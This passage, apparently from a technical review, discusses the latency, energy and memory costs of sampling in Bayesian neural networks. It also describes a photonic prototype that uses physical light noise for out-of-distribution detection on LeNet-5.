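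A "single pass" can take much longer than an ordinary one. On LeNet-5, the probabilistic version takes as long as 13 ordinary passes because it calculates variances as well as means and uses more complicated functions. Five compiled samples could be faster and would provide 80 percent of the possible gain in Brier score. The overhead Li and colleagues reported on the vision transformer was small partly because only its last two blocks had random weights.

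Sharing most of the network saved more time. On the same processor, an ordinary LeNet-5 took 8.2 milliseconds to process 128 images, while a LeNet-5 with ten repulsive heads took 7.9 and a deep ensemble of ten networks took 81.7. The heads added 2.7 percent to the arithmetic, so their slightly faster time is probably due to variation in compilation or timing. In a much smaller regression network, ten heads tripled both the arithmetic and the running time because the heads made up a large part of the network.

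These experiments measured latency but not energy, and one does not determine the other. Suppose each forward pass takes 4 milliseconds and uses 1 joule. Fifty samples on one processor take 200 milliseconds and use 50 joules. On 50 processors they can finish in 4 milliseconds, but they still use 50 joules, plus the energy needed to distribute the image and collect the results. Parallel execution also conflicts with adaptive stopping, because a system that starts 50 samples at once cannot skip the other 34 when the first 16 are enough to decide the label.

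Running samples in parallel saves some energy if they share overhead, such as keeping a processor switched on or reading weights from memory. Dropout samples can share one set of weights, but with 50 stored HMC samples the hardware must read 50 sets for every batch of images. According to *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), the memory needed to store several sets of weights makes both Markov chain samples and ensembles impractical on small embedded devices. Larger batches reduce the reading per image, but a device that must process each image immediately cannot wait to fill a batch.

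Analog hardware could reduce the energy per sample by using physical noise instead of computed random numbers. Klein describes a prototype that represents activations, the values passed between layers, as pulses of light whose intensity fluctuates randomly. The randomness is in the activations rather than the weights because the chip can change its stored weights only slowly. Different wavelengths carry independent samples through the chip simultaneously.

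To be useful for a BNN, the noise must be adjustable. If a pulse contains n photons on average, the variance of the count is $n + n^2/M$, where M was about 10.6 in the prototype. One pulse of 100 photons has a standard deviation of about 32, while ten independent pulses of ten photons have a combined standard deviation of about 14. Splitting the same amount of light into more pulses therefore reduces the noise without changing the mean, down to a limit set by electronic noise.

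Klein and colleagues trained a modified LeNet-5 with this kind of noise on the handwritten digits 0 to 8. Mutual information clearly separated those digits from 9, which the network had never seen. The result supports using physical noise for out-of-distribution detection on a simple task, but they report no energy measurement to show how much the chip saves per prediction.
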